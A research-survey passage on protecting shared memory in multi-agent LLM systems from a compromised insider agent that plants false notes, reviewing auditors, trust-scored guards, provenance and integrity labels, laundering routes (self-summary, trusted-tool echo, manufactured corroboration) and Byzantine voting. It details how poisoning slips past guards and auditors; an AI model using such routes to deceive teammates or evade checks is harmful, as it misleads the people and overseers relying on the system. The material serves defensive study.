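The discussion in which an insider plants a false note may contain more clues than the note itself. Ahn and Chang therefore used GPT-5.4-mini as an auditor to read transcripts of their attack, MIMPA, and look for agents that seemed to work against the team. For each target question, the auditor read the debate on that question and the three earlier debates that the insider had chosen for its note. It rated each transcript from 0 to 100 for suspicion and flagged those above 50. Ahn and Chang counted an attack as successful only if the auditor flagged none of the four transcripts.

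The results for GPT-5.4-nano with the simple store were as follows.

| Questions | Attack success without auditor | Attack success with auditor | Cases with a planting debate flagged | Cases with the target debate flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 32.5% | 15.7% | 27.7% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.5% | 45.8% | 33.7% | 21.7% |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% | 67.2% | 3.0% | 19.4% |

The auditor caught about half of the successful attacks on MMLU-Pro, but only 8 of the 53 on medical questions. Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to whether the reasoning can be checked. If one agent shows a calculation on an MMLU-Pro question and another gives a different total, an auditor can redo the calculation and see which agent is wrong. A false claim about which drug is safe for a heart patient can't be checked this way from the transcript, so the auditor must already have the relevant medical knowledge.

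A company could let the auditor check a claim such as the supplier's account number by requiring the researcher to attach a document or by giving the auditor access to an independent record. The auditor in these tests had only the transcripts.

The reductions overstate the protection, because the auditor did not block anything. A flag on the target debate comes after the team has answered, which in a purchasing team would be too late unless payments waited for the audit. Only a flag on a planting debate could keep the note out of memory, and on medical questions the auditor raised one in only 3.0% of cases, even though the note was unrelated to the question under discussion.

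Ahn and Chang also gave the auditor only transcripts from attacks, so they could not measure its false-alarm rate. They instructed it not to treat ordinary disagreement as suspicious, but did not test whether it followed that instruction on honest debates. It could have performed better on MMLU-Pro partly because it tends to flag any argument over a calculation.

### Strangers and trusted members

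Many guards treat a writer's identity as evidence about the entry, which helps against outsiders but favours insiders. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) shows this trade-off clearly. Its guard accepts a proposed entry, sends it to a person for review or quarantines it. The guard assigns the source a trust value $T$ of 0 for an unverified outsider, 0.5 for cases in between and 1 for a verified member of the organisation.

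The guard quarantines everything from an unverified outsider, whatever the text contains. In the tests, it stopped every outside attack with each of four text classifiers, because the rule applies regardless of the classifier's verdict. It would also quarantine a genuine supplier's email about a new account if the sender was unverified.

For other sources, the guard calculates a risk score,

$$R = 0.25(1 - T) + 0.30\,s + 0.20\,u + 0.15\,d + 0.10\,a,$$

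where $s$ measures how dangerous the text appears, $u$ how far the writer lacks permission for the parts of the system affected, $d$ the projected harm to security and $a$ the share of the system affected. A score of 0.70 or more leads to quarantine.

For a verified insider, $1 - T$ is zero, and so is the projected harm $d$, because the guard multiplies by $1 - T$ when estimating it. The remaining weights add up to 0.60, so no entry from a verified insider can reach 0.70, however dangerous it looks. Roy and Basu chose this deliberately because they prefer to send an insider's dangerous writes to a person instead of blocking them automatically.

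The choice leaves the text classifier to identify entries that need review. Roy and Basu gave a simulated insider more and more permissions. Once the insider had permission for everything, the best classifier still sent a person 91% of the writes that needed review, while the worst sent 2.7%.

They also wrote ten pairs of requests that looked alike but called for different decisions. In one pair, an engineer asked the system to store a new importance rating for a server, but only one version included the owner's approval. No classifier got both versions right in more than three of the ten pairs, and two classifiers failed on every pair.

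The main tests used 1,000 scenarios that GPT-4 wrote, set in an invented company, so the exact rates may not carry over to real offices. The ceiling of 0.60 follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the scenarios.

This guard would accept the supplier note as a routine fact from a verified member with the right permissions. The one exception is that an entry affecting a component rated as highly critical goes to review even if it seems harmless. If the company had rated its payment records that way, a person would have seen the note, but would have had only the information available to the guard unless they contacted the supplier.

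### False alarms and the limits of detection

A guard can always catch more poison by rejecting more entries. In one run by Sunil and colleagues, a trust filter examined 23 candidate entries, including two attack queries, and rejected all 23. The filter kept the poison out by storing nothing, so it protected the agent no better than removing its memory would have.

*MAFIA* (2026) found a less extreme version of the problem in A-MemGuard, a defence that compares the reasoning that different retrieved entries lead to and flags entries that seem inconsistent or unsafe. On medical records, it flagged 72% to 81% of the retrieved copies of poisoned entries, depending on the patients, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. *MAFIA* concludes that this is too many false alarms for A-MemGuard to serve as a defence on its own.

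Such rates are even less useful when poisoned entries are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 retrieved entries were poisoned, a guard with the most favourable of these figures would correctly flag 81 entries and wrongly flag about 4,060, so only about one in 51 flagged entries would be poisoned. A guard with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, like the filter in *Utility Under Attack*, would wrongly flag only about 150. But that filter caught none of the plain falsehoods, which an insider has most reason to write.

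MAPLE-Guard did little damage to ordinary work. Without an attack, it changed teams' accuracy by between $-1.5$ and $+7.0$ percentage points across ten combinations of model and task set, and lowered it in three. That is encouraging for a guard that relies on metadata, but accuracy doesn't measure how many good entries the guard withheld.

Detection can still make an insider's work harder. It is likely to catch an agent that writes commands, floods the store or keeps contradicting known facts, so an insider has to write sparingly and choose claims that are hard to check. Risk scores can also help a company decide which entries a person should review. But a low score means only that a guard found nothing wrong, so a buyer should not treat it as confirmation that an account number is right. Before paying into a new account, the company needs to ask the supplier, using contact details that the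 researcher did not supply.

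## Whether an entry's authority can be limited without judging its text

The company in the supplier case could have protected its money without knowing whether the researcher's note was true. It needed a rule that such a note may inform a price comparison but not decide where a payment goes. To apply such a rule, the system records who wrote each entry and which channel the content came through, then sets the entry's authority based on that origin. An insider can still write whatever it likes, but persuasive wording does not give an entry more authority.

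This approach is also difficult, because the system has to track an entry's origin while agents summarise, merge and reuse it, and the company has to decide which writers may cause which actions.

### Integrity levels

The idea is much older than language models. In 1976 Dorothy Denning described information-flow control, which gives each piece of data a level and controls where data of each level may go. K. J. Biba's 1977 report used levels to protect integrity, meaning how far a system can rely on its data. In Biba's scheme, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it, so unreliable data never affects anything more reliable.

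A complete ban on reading unreliable data would make most agents useless, because their work involves web pages and emails. Recent designs for agent memory let the agent read such material but lower the level of whatever it writes afterwards. If an entry $c$ derives from the sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$, then

$$\text{level}(c) \le \min\big(\text{level}(s_1), \dots, \text{level}(s_n)\big).$$

A summary that draws on both the company's own contract and a stranger's web page gets the web page's level of authority, however sensible it sounds.

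Integrity rules stop writers from influencing what they shouldn't, unlike the more familiar secrecy rules, which restrict what readers can see.

### Rules about who may read and write

Most work on permissions for shared memory concerns secrecy. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for several users who share several agents. The system records which agents each user may call and which resources, such as databases and tools, each agent may use. These permissions can change over time. Every memory entry permanently lists when it was created, which user it came from, which agents produced it and which resources they used.

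When agent $a$ works for user $u$ at time $t$, it may read an entry $m$ only if

$$\mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t).$$

An agent can read an entry only if the user has permission to call every agent that produced the entry and the reading agent has access to every resource used to produce it. The check uses current permissions, so an agent that loses access to a payroll database also loses access to older entries that drew on it. Separate rules for writing can remove names or block certain kinds of content.

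These rules would not have protected the buyer. An employee in purchasing is allowed to call all three agents and the buyer is allowed to use the web, so the buyer can read the false note. If the buyer had no web access, the rules would hide the note, but also every genuine price comparison that drew on the web. The stored fields are still useful, because integrity rules need the same record of writers and sources.

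Even secrecy rules are hard to apply to memory. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memory in 91 long episodes involving several people, and found a consistent tension between giving useful answers, respecting access limits and honouring deletion requests. *AIM* (2026) builds access limits into the search index, so a search cannot return another user's private memories whatever the model does.

Developers can also record an entry's origin without using it to restrict access. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a documentation page from the database company Neo4j, warns that storing a field with an entry does not automatically restrict who can read the entry. One of Neo4j's search functions accepts a session identifier but does not filter results by it.

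### Signatures and derivation records

A record of origin is of little use if an attacker can alter it. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) protects the record with digital signatures. Each principal, including each agent, signs its entries with a private key, so nobody without that key can write under its name or change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log stores a fingerprint of every entry and records each deletion.

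A signature proves that the researcher wrote the note, but not where the researcher got the account number. MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries were in the prompt when an agent wrote a new one. Each of these links has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the older entry influenced the new one. Each entry also has a level of distrust $d$, from 0 for trusted content to 3 for outside content. A new entry $c$ takes the highest level among the parents $p$ to which it has a strong link:

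$$d(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} d(p),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate checks the levels of the entries that supplied its details.

Ouyang and Hou tried three scripted attacks, once each. Signatures alone stopped poisoned entries from an unregistered writer, but not an entry stored under the agent's own name or one that an agent had summarised from outside text. The full MemLineage system stopped all three attacks. The tests with live models were small. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

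Weights estimated by a language model are a weak point, because the system fully trusts any entry that has no link stronger than the threshold. In one simulated chain of summaries, the weight started at 0.9 and shrank by 30% at each further step. By the fifth step it was $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, below a threshold of 0.3, so the system trusted a memory derived from outside text. Operators can avoid this by giving full weight to everything in the prompt, but then more harmless entries lose their trusted status.

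An insider can more easily write an entry with no recorded parents. MemLineage trusts such an entry under its default settings, which favour usefulness. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that rely on such an entry, but according to Ouyang and Hou's analysis, it would also block a legitimate instruction that the user had stored directly. MemLineage does not defend against stolen keys, and a compromised researcher agent would not need to steal one because it can sign with its own.

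### How attackers launder an entry

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, studies laundering, in which an attacker hides an entry's untrusted origin but keeps its effect. Louck describes three routes:

- **Self-summary.** An agent reads a hostile page and saves the claim in its own words, so the claim looks like the agent's own note.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** A tool that the system trusts returns text that the attacker controls, and the text appears to come from the tool.
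- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants the same claim in several places so that it seems to have independent support.

Let $D(x)$ be the authority that a defence gives to an entry $x$, and let $T$ be any series of these laundering steps. Louck calls a defence malleable if, for some entry and some series of steps,

$$D(T(x)) > D(x).$$

In other words, an attacker can gain authority for an entry without the consent of anyone entitled to give it. Louck's own system, TMA-NM, aims to make this impossible:

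1. The system labels an entry when it is written, according to the channel it came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool may cause an action. An agent's own note may inform an answer, and outside content may not cause any action.
2. Anything derived from outside content keeps the lowest label. The system cannot see inside most tools, so a tool's output takes the lowest label among its inputs.
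3. Before a payment, a change of settings or a transfer of data, a gate checks where the critical detail came from, such as the payee. If it came from outside content, the gate requires support from two independent trusted principals or fresh approval from the user.
4. The system records every decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

A user's approval covers a single action with a specific payee and amount and expires after one use, so an attacker can't get a payment approved and then swap the account number. Principals count as independent only if they have different identities, different administrators and no common source of data. Louck's example of two independent sources is an internal registry and a confirmation from a bank.

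### The proofs and tests of TMA-NM

Louck states three theorems about a small model of such a system. The model has three memory slots, allows at most two sessions and requires two supporting principals. A program checked every state the model can reach.

- **Malleable defences are not enough.** If a gate decides by an entry's text, or by a derivation link that laundering can remove, an attacker can get a forbidden action through. The program found an example in which an agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
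- **Labelling at the time of writing is necessary.** Without it, the model can reach a state in which untrusted content causes a forbidden action.
- **TMA-NM's rules are sufficient.** None of the 3,270 states that the model can reach under these rules violates the security condition.

These results are about the small model. Louck extends the third theorem towards larger systems by showing that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Part of that argument was done by hand, and there is not yet a full machine-checked proof for any number of entries and sessions.

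Louck then tested five approaches with eight models, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. These models are now at least about a year old. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as a payment.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Genuine, supported actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the text | 0% | 68% | 100% |
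| Derivation records | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Scoring the text stopped every direct attack, but it stopped no more laundered attacks than having no defence did. In a separate test with three models, Louck varied how suspicious an entry had to look before a language model blocked it. A threshold strict enough to stop all laundered attacks also blocked every genuine action, while one loose enough to allow every genuine action let through 25.9% of the attacks.

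The 47% for derivation records depends on how Louck represented that approach. Louck wrote a simple rule to stand in for systems like MemLineage. A summary could lose the link to its source, and the rule then treated the entry as trusted. In Ouyang and Hou's own test, linking each new entry to everything in the prompt stopped a laundered summary. Louck also tried a stricter rule that refused entries without a clear record. This stopped self-summaries but still allowed 74% of trusted-tool echoes, because their records correctly pointed to a trusted tool.

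The 0% for TMA-NM follows almost directly from its rule. Once the system has labelled a payee correctly, no wording can get that payee past the gate, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies the rule. They also show that TMA-NM works against attacks Louck did not invent. Four published attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and in none of 1,152 runs with TMA-NM.

The 100% for genuine actions also may not hold outside the benchmark, which supplied the two supporting sources. When Louck removed the option of gaining authority through such support, no attacks succeeded, but task success fell from 96% to 77%. A real company may often lack two independent sources, in which case a user has to confirm the action. Louck did not measure how often this would happen.

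TMA-NM covers a single agent's memory, not memory shared between agents, and Louck assumes that the system labels every origin correctly. In the test closest to an insider attack, compromised trusted principals vouched for a malicious value. One compromised principal could not get the action past the gate, but two independent ones succeeded in 67% of attempts. Requiring three supporters reduced this to zero. Two compromised principals from the same administrative domain also succeeded 67% of the time when the gate counted them separately, but never when it treated them as one source.

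### A hostile user of the same memory

*SAFE-Mem* covers an adversary with legitimate access to the shared memory. Its main idea is that an entry can have enough authority for one use but too little for another. It sorts claims into five kinds, ordered by how much they constrain the agent: a description of what a source said, an attribute of a person or thing, a preference, a rule, and a permission.

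A claim's source limits how high it can rank. A principal's own words can establish any kind of claim, but only about that principal. Another party in a conversation can establish attributes of itself, and an outside document can establish only a description. If $\kappa(c)$ is the kind of claim and $\alpha(c)$ is the highest kind its source can establish, then the claim's effective level is

$$\lambda(c) = \min\big(\kappa(c), \alpha(c)\big).$$

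Suppose a web page falsely states that a user's team has approved a certain password manager. The claim looks like a permission, but the system treats it only as a description because it comes from a web page. The agent can report the claim if the user asks what the page said, but the system keeps it out of the prompt when the user asks which password manager to adopt.

*SAFE-Mem* tested the design against MINJA, the attack in which one user plants false records so that a doctor's question about one patient returns another patient's data. The agent used GPT-4o-mini and answered questions by writing and running code. With the defence in place, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the doctor's questions, but none of that code ran.

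The system stopped the code by checking each entry's scope, meaning whom its authority covers. The request contained the number of the doctor's patient. The other patient's number appeared only in entries written by another user, who had no authority over the doctor's work, so the system refused any call that used that number. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 30 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. Refusing the call prevented a wrong answer, but it didn't give the doctor the right patient's record, and that might be enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt the hospital's work.

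### The cost of isolation

A simpler defence would be to give each user a separate memory. *SAFE-Mem* compared defences by the share of attacks that ran and the share of memories each defence removed from those retrieved for harmless questions.

| Defence | Attacks that ran | Harmless uses of memory lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0% |
| A-MemGuard | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| MemLineage | 88.9% | 0% |
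| TMA-NM | 0% | 70.4% |
| A separate memory for each user | 0% | 71.4% |
| SAFE-Mem | 0% | 2.0% |
| SAFE-Mem without the scope check | 44.4% | 2.0% |

Separate memories stopped the attack, but they also removed most of what the agent would have retrieved for harmless questions. TMA-NM removed almost as much. MemLineage did not help, presumably because the false records came from a legitimate user and were not based on any outside document.

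The comparison is somewhat unfair to TMA-NM, which Louck did not design for shared memory. *SAFE-Mem* also interpreted TMA-NM's rules strictly, withholding every entry derived from outside content. Louck would let such entries influence an answer and block only the actions that depend on them.

The strict reading also hurt performance on ordinary memory tasks. On a large set of attacks through outside documents, TMA-NM and SAFE-Mem both cut attack success with GPT-5.6-terra from 26.7% to under 3%. But when users had asked the agent to remember something, TMA-NM could later supply it only 9.6% of the time, compared with 86.3% for SAFE-Mem. Users often make such requests while sharing a document, and TMA-NM then gave the user's own words the document's low level, whereas SAFE-Mem labels each sentence separately.

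When *SAFE-Mem* tested the looser reading of TMA-NM with GPT-4o-mini, 39.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 49.8% without a defence. This is consistent with Louck's 0%, because *SAFE-Mem* also counted answers that endorsed the attacker's claim, while Louck counted only actions. The looser reading could be acceptable to a company that mainly worries about payments, but not to one whose employees rely on the agent's advice.

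*SAFE-Mem* also gives evidence on whether accurate labels are enough to protect readers of shared memory. One version showed the model entries that lacked the authority for a request, with an accurate label, instead of withholding them. Attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. These rates are still well below those without a defence, but the protection depends on how well the model follows the label.

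SAFE-Mem also relies on some judgement, because a language model decides what kind of claim each request needs and sometimes gets it wrong. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels 85.3% of the time on whether a request needed more than a description. But the model sees only the request when it makes this decision, so an attacker can't influence it by changing the wording of an entry. *SAFE-Mem* tested this by rewriting every attack in four ways, for instance with a forged signature from the account owner. Attack success changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

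### The false account number under these rules

If an honest researcher had copied the account number from a forged web page, TMA-NM would have labelled it as outside content. The buyer could have read the note, but the gate would have held the payment until two independent sources or a user confirmed the new account. MemLineage would also have blocked the payment if the link to the web page survived.

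A hostile researcher that invents the number is harder to stop. Its note does not come from a web page, so MemLineage's default settings could treat it as trusted. TMA-NM's labels let an agent's own note inform an answer but not cause an action, which should block the payment. However, Louck's step-by-step procedure for the gate looks only for values from untrusted content and allows all others, so taken literally, it would approve the payment. A designer adapting TMA-NM to shared memory would have to treat other agents' unsupported claims as untrusted.

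SAFE-Mem's rules would stop the payment if the company treated each agent as a separate principal. The invoice shows the old account number, the new one appears only in the researcher's entry, and the researcher has no authority over the buyer.

But the same rules would also delay a genuine change of account. Ouyang and Hou's gate can sometimes repair an action by replacing a suspicious detail with one from a trusted source. In 13 tests that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this kind of gate blocked every value from the attacker and still completed 9 of the tasks, while a cruder rule that blocked any sensitive action near untrusted text completed none. In the supplier case, the gate could pay the old account shown on the invoice, which would be right if the note were false but wrong if the supplier had changed banks.

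To let genuine changes through, the company has to give somebody authority over suppliers' bank details. The researcher is the obvious choice because its job is to record them, but if the rules name it as a trusted source for those details, its false note will have that authority too. TMA-NM's two-source requirement would not help, because it applies only to values from untrusted content. Louck notes that values from a trusted tool go through without any prompt.

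A company worried about insiders would therefore need to require a second source for every new account, no matter who proposes it. This is the accounting principle of separation of duty, which David Clark and David Wilson applied to computer security in 1987. The reviewer could not serve as the second source, since it reads the same shared memory, and neither could a supplier register that someone fills in from the researcher's notes. Louck suggests two sources for routine, reversible actions, more for large payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and fresh approval from a user for the most dangerous ones.

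### What an insider can still do

Payment controls do not stop an insider from lying about other matters in its remit. The researcher could report false prices or delivery times that favour an accomplice who is a registered supplier. The buyer would then order from the accomplice, and the payment would pass every check because the bank account is genuine. *SAFE-Mem* acknowledges that false facts which borrow no authority are outside its scope and suggests adding defences that examine content.

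Louck found that poisoned memories still often influenced answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, which is designed to control only actions. If the buyer only recommends a supplier and an employee places the order, no gate checks the note.

The rules could also allow the kind of attack that Ahn and Chang tested, in which a false note in a saved debate changes a team's answer to an exam question, because answering the question triggers no payment or other controlled action. SAFE-Mem lets any entry inform a request for a fact about the world, so a poisoned note about a drug could still reach the agents, though it would be labeled as a description. It is unknown how much that label would reduce the attack's success.

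An insider can also try to persuade whoever gives the approval. *SAFE-Mem* treats anything a principal explicitly asks to keep as the principal's own, even if someone talked the principal into asking. In the supplier case, the gate might prompt an employee to confirm the new account. If the employee checks the number by searching the shared memory, the search will return the researcher's note.

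## Whether agreement among agents protects shared memory

An employee who checks the researcher's note by searching the shared memory learns nothing new. The company could also require several agents to approve an entry before the system stores it, so that one insider could not write alone. Computer scientists have studied groups with hostile members since about 1980 and know how many honest members such a group needs to agree. However, agents can agree on a false entry as easily as on a true one unless they have separate ways of checking it.

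### Agreement with a lying member

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a member of a group may behave in any way at all, including telling different members different things. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must coordinate an attack although some of them are traitors. In the standard setting, where members exchange unsigned messages, a group of $n$ members can guarantee agreement despite $f$ Byzantine members only if

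$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), exact agreement also takes at least $f + 1$ rounds of messages.

With $f = 1$, the minimum is four members, and the supplier case shows why three are too few. Suppose the researcher tells the buyer that an account number ends in 12, but the reviewer claims that the researcher said 47. Either the researcher sent different numbers or the reviewer is lying. The buyer sees the same messages in both cases, so it must respond the same way. If the reviewer is lying, the buyer must accept 12, because an honest researcher sent it. The buyer must therefore also accept 12 when the researcher is lying. By the same reasoning, an honest reviewer that heard 47 must accept 47, so a lying researcher can leave the buyer and the reviewer with different numbers.

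Adding a fourth agent, such as an accountant, solves the problem. The buyer, the reviewer and the accountant tell one another what they heard from the researcher, and each takes the majority. If the researcher is honest and one receiver lies, each honest receiver still has two true reports against one false one. If the researcher is lying, all three receivers are honest and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same result, using an agreed fallback if all three differ. Signatures can reduce the number of agents required, because the reviewer could not then forge a message from the researcher.

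But the researcher can also give all three agents the same false number, in which case the procedure works as designed and they agree on the wrong account. Byzantine agreement establishes which entry the researcher wrote. That was never in doubt in the supplier case, because a single shared store already shows every reader the same entry. The theory is more useful when several organisations keep their own copies of a memory and need the copies to match.

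### Why language models strain the theory

The classical guarantees allow for any behaviour by hostile members, including unpredictable behaviour, but they assume that honest members follow the procedure, which language models do unreliably. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* is therefore too sweeping when it argues that the guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents because the theory assumes deterministic and verifiable behaviour.

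Two honest agents may describe the same fact in different words, so software can't count their votes just by comparing text. Other agents may also be unable to tell an honest agent's mistake from sabotage. A group of seven tolerates two Byzantine members, but hostile text can spread to a third member, as it did in Zha and Wang's worm tests, and the honest members may not notice that the guarantee no longer holds.

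Copies of one model can also share errors. If all seven agents run on the same model and it misreads a certain kind of invoice, all seven may be faulty at once. The survey suggests using different model families to make it harder for an attack to spread, since text that takes over one model may fail on another. This would help less against a false account number, which is equally believable to every model.

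*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well language models agree when the task is as easy as possible. Agents started with random numbers between 0 and 50 and had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of them, with no preference about which. Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs, but only 59.1% when its instructions mentioned that hostile agents might be present.

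When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones, the group mostly failed by running out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. An insider might similarly find it easier to stop a voting system from storing anything than to get a false entry approved. However, any honest agent's starting number counted as valid, so the experiment could not test whether agents would agree on a falsehood. Both models tested were small and are now fairly old.

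*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* likewise found that language-model agents can fail to agree even when $n \ge 3f + 1$, where a suitable algorithm would succeed. A designer can avoid some of these failures by having ordinary software exchange and count the votes, so that the models only judge the entries. This makes the voting reliable, but the models can still misjudge entries.

### A theorem that isn't there

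To support its view, the survey says Jo and Park prove that language-model agents need new ways of verifying behaviour that no classical protocol provides. But *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) contains no such theorem or proof. It presents and tests a working system that uses established Byzantine methods.

In one system, worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. Software combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, which limits the influence of a few extreme scores. The design assumes signed messages, a known maximum delay and an honest majority in both groups.

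In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when up to six hostile evaluators joined. With seven, it chose the hostile worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. The honest evaluators were also unreliable. With one hostile evaluator present, a wrong answer from an honest worker received a combined score of 83 out of 100, higher than the scores of two of the correct answers. The hostile workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, which made detection easier.

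The survey may still be right that language models need better verification, but Jo and Park did not prove it.

### Letting each agent judge its neighbours

A vote can give more weight to agents that are more confident. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes a method of this kind, CP-WBFT, and reports that it performs well even when 85.7% of agents are faulty, which is six out of seven. An insider can simply claim to be certain, however. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, therefore designed a method in which agents ignore one another's stated confidence:

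1. Each agent answers the question alone and scores its own answer for correctness, from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, the agents it can exchange messages with, and scores the answers it receives from them.
3. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, then repeats the exchange.

Each reliable agent may have at most $F$ Byzantine neighbours, and Lee and colleagues count honest but weak agents as Byzantine. A large network could contain many more than $F$ hostile agents if they were spread out. In a shared memory, though, every reader is in effect a neighbour of every writer, so $F$ becomes a limit for the whole team.

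The network also needs enough connections for correct answers to keep spreading after agents discard some of their messages. Lee and colleagues require it to be $(F+1)$-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside its own group.

The tests used teams of seven and nine agents over six rounds, with $F = 3$. The hostile agents repeated answers from a weak model and claimed complete confidence. The table gives the share of problems on which most of the non-hostile agents were right at the end, with ranges for different network layouts.

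| Problems | Team | CP-WBFT | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 hostile | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 30 competition maths problems | 6 strong, 2 weak, 1 hostile | 23–43% | 87–90% |
| HMMT-25, a harder maths competition | 4 strong, 3 hostile | 10% | 93% |

The comparison favours the new method because CP-WBFT relies on confidence scores, which the attack falsifies. The last row is still striking because three of the team's seven members are hostile, and the classical limit requires at least ten members to tolerate three hostile ones. This doesn't contradict the theory, since the new method does not guarantee agreement and the strong agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, could check the mathematics themselves.

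However, those four agents had solved every HMMT-25 problem before consulting any other agent, and six rounds of consultation lowered their accuracy to 93%. The method limited the harm from hostile agents, but the honest agents would have done better on these problems without consultation.

The method would not protect the supplier's payment either. It guarantees mathematically that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent, as scored by the agent itself. This guarantee helps little if the agent can't tell a true answer from a false one, as with the account number. Lee and colleagues studied questions with checkable answers and did not test stored memory, tool use or more than one kind of hostile behaviour.

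### Avoiding hostile partners

Agents can also protect themselves by learning which other agents to avoid. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Exchange Protocol, which lets agents with different owners exchange selected memories, tool results and skills. Each agent keeps a signed log of how useful and safe its exchanges were, and later chooses partners with good records.

The protocol uses group agreement more narrowly, to approve a shortened version of the log when it grows long. Approval requires a quorum, meaning a required number or weight of votes. The quorum confirms what the log contains, so if an agent sent a false memory, the log would still be correct in recording that exchange.

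Wang and colleagues tested the protocol on coding tasks in which 0%, 10% or 40% of the agents were hostile. The hostile agents seemed normal until another agent contacted them, then returned plausible but false information. The table shows how much the agent team's score fell compared with the 0% case.

| How agents find help | 10% hostile | 40% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Ask peers they already know | 1.7% | 100% |
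| Ask every known peer they can reach | 0% | 35% |
| AEP | 0% | 3.5% |

The 10% test is weak evidence for AEP, because asking every reachable peer also led to no loss. At 40%, AEP did much better than the other two approaches. Half of its agents' early contacts were with hostile agents, but by the end none were, while the share of hostile contacts under the other two didn't change. Adding a filter for harmful text to those two approaches gave mixed results. At 40%, it halved the loss from asking known peers, but at 10% that loss rose from 1.7% to 35.7%, which suggests that the scores vary a good deal between runs.

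These hostile agents could be detected because they returned bad information whenever another agent contacted them. A researcher agent with months of accurate work and one false note would be harder to avoid, for the same reason that trust scores miss such an agent.

Wang and colleagues also compared AEP with fully shared memory, and report that privacy leaks and injections succeeded 100% of the time with shared memory and never with AEP. Their two-sentence description of the comparison omits the team size, access rules and attack details. An injection counted as successful once an agent accepted the hostile content into its prompt or memory, even if its answer didn't change. A store that lets every agent read and write everything would score close to 100% on both measures by design. The result is therefore weak evidence against shared memory that has permissions or checks, and it doesn't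 show how often poisoned entries cause harm.

### Voters who have read the same entry

Majority voting works well when voters make mistakes independently. Suppose each of three agents is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong together, which happens with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028.$$

Now suppose that the agents make no mistakes of their own, but in 10% of decisions they all retrieve the same poisoned entry and follow it. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, so testing them individually would show no difference, but whenever one agent is wrong, all the others are wrong too.

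| Why each agent is wrong 10% of the time | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 9 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| One poisoned entry that all follow | 10% | 10% |

Real agents do not always follow what they read. If each agent that retrieves the entry has an 80% chance of following it, independently of the others, a majority of three follows it 89.6% of the time and a majority of nine 98.0%. Whenever each agent's chance is above 50%, adding voters makes the attacker more likely to succeed. Ahn and Chang's experiments suggest that an entry can be that persuasive, since honest agents that had read a poisoned entry favoured the insider's answer on average, even before any discussion.

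Discussion among the agents is unlikely to make their votes independent again if they can all cite the same entry. The company could instead ask some agents to vote before they search the shared memory, or limit them to sources the researcher cannot edit.

### When a quorum is worth its cost

If up to $f$ agents may be hostile, a rule requiring $2f + 1$ approvals ensures that most of those who approve an entry are honest. The honest agents can provide that many approvals without help only if

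$$n - f \ge 2f + 1,$$

which is the classical limit again. With one possible insider, the company would need four voters and three approvals. Requiring all four would let the insider block every entry.

A simple vote of this kind takes four model calls per entry, but discussion takes many more. Lee and colleagues' method takes $n(1 + 2T)$ calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, so over six rounds a team of seven makes 91 calls and a team of nine makes 117. At 1,000 entries a day, the team of seven would make 91,000 calls just to decide what to remember. Jo and Park's evaluators took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, which would be acceptable for a change of bank account but not for a note that another agent needs immediately.

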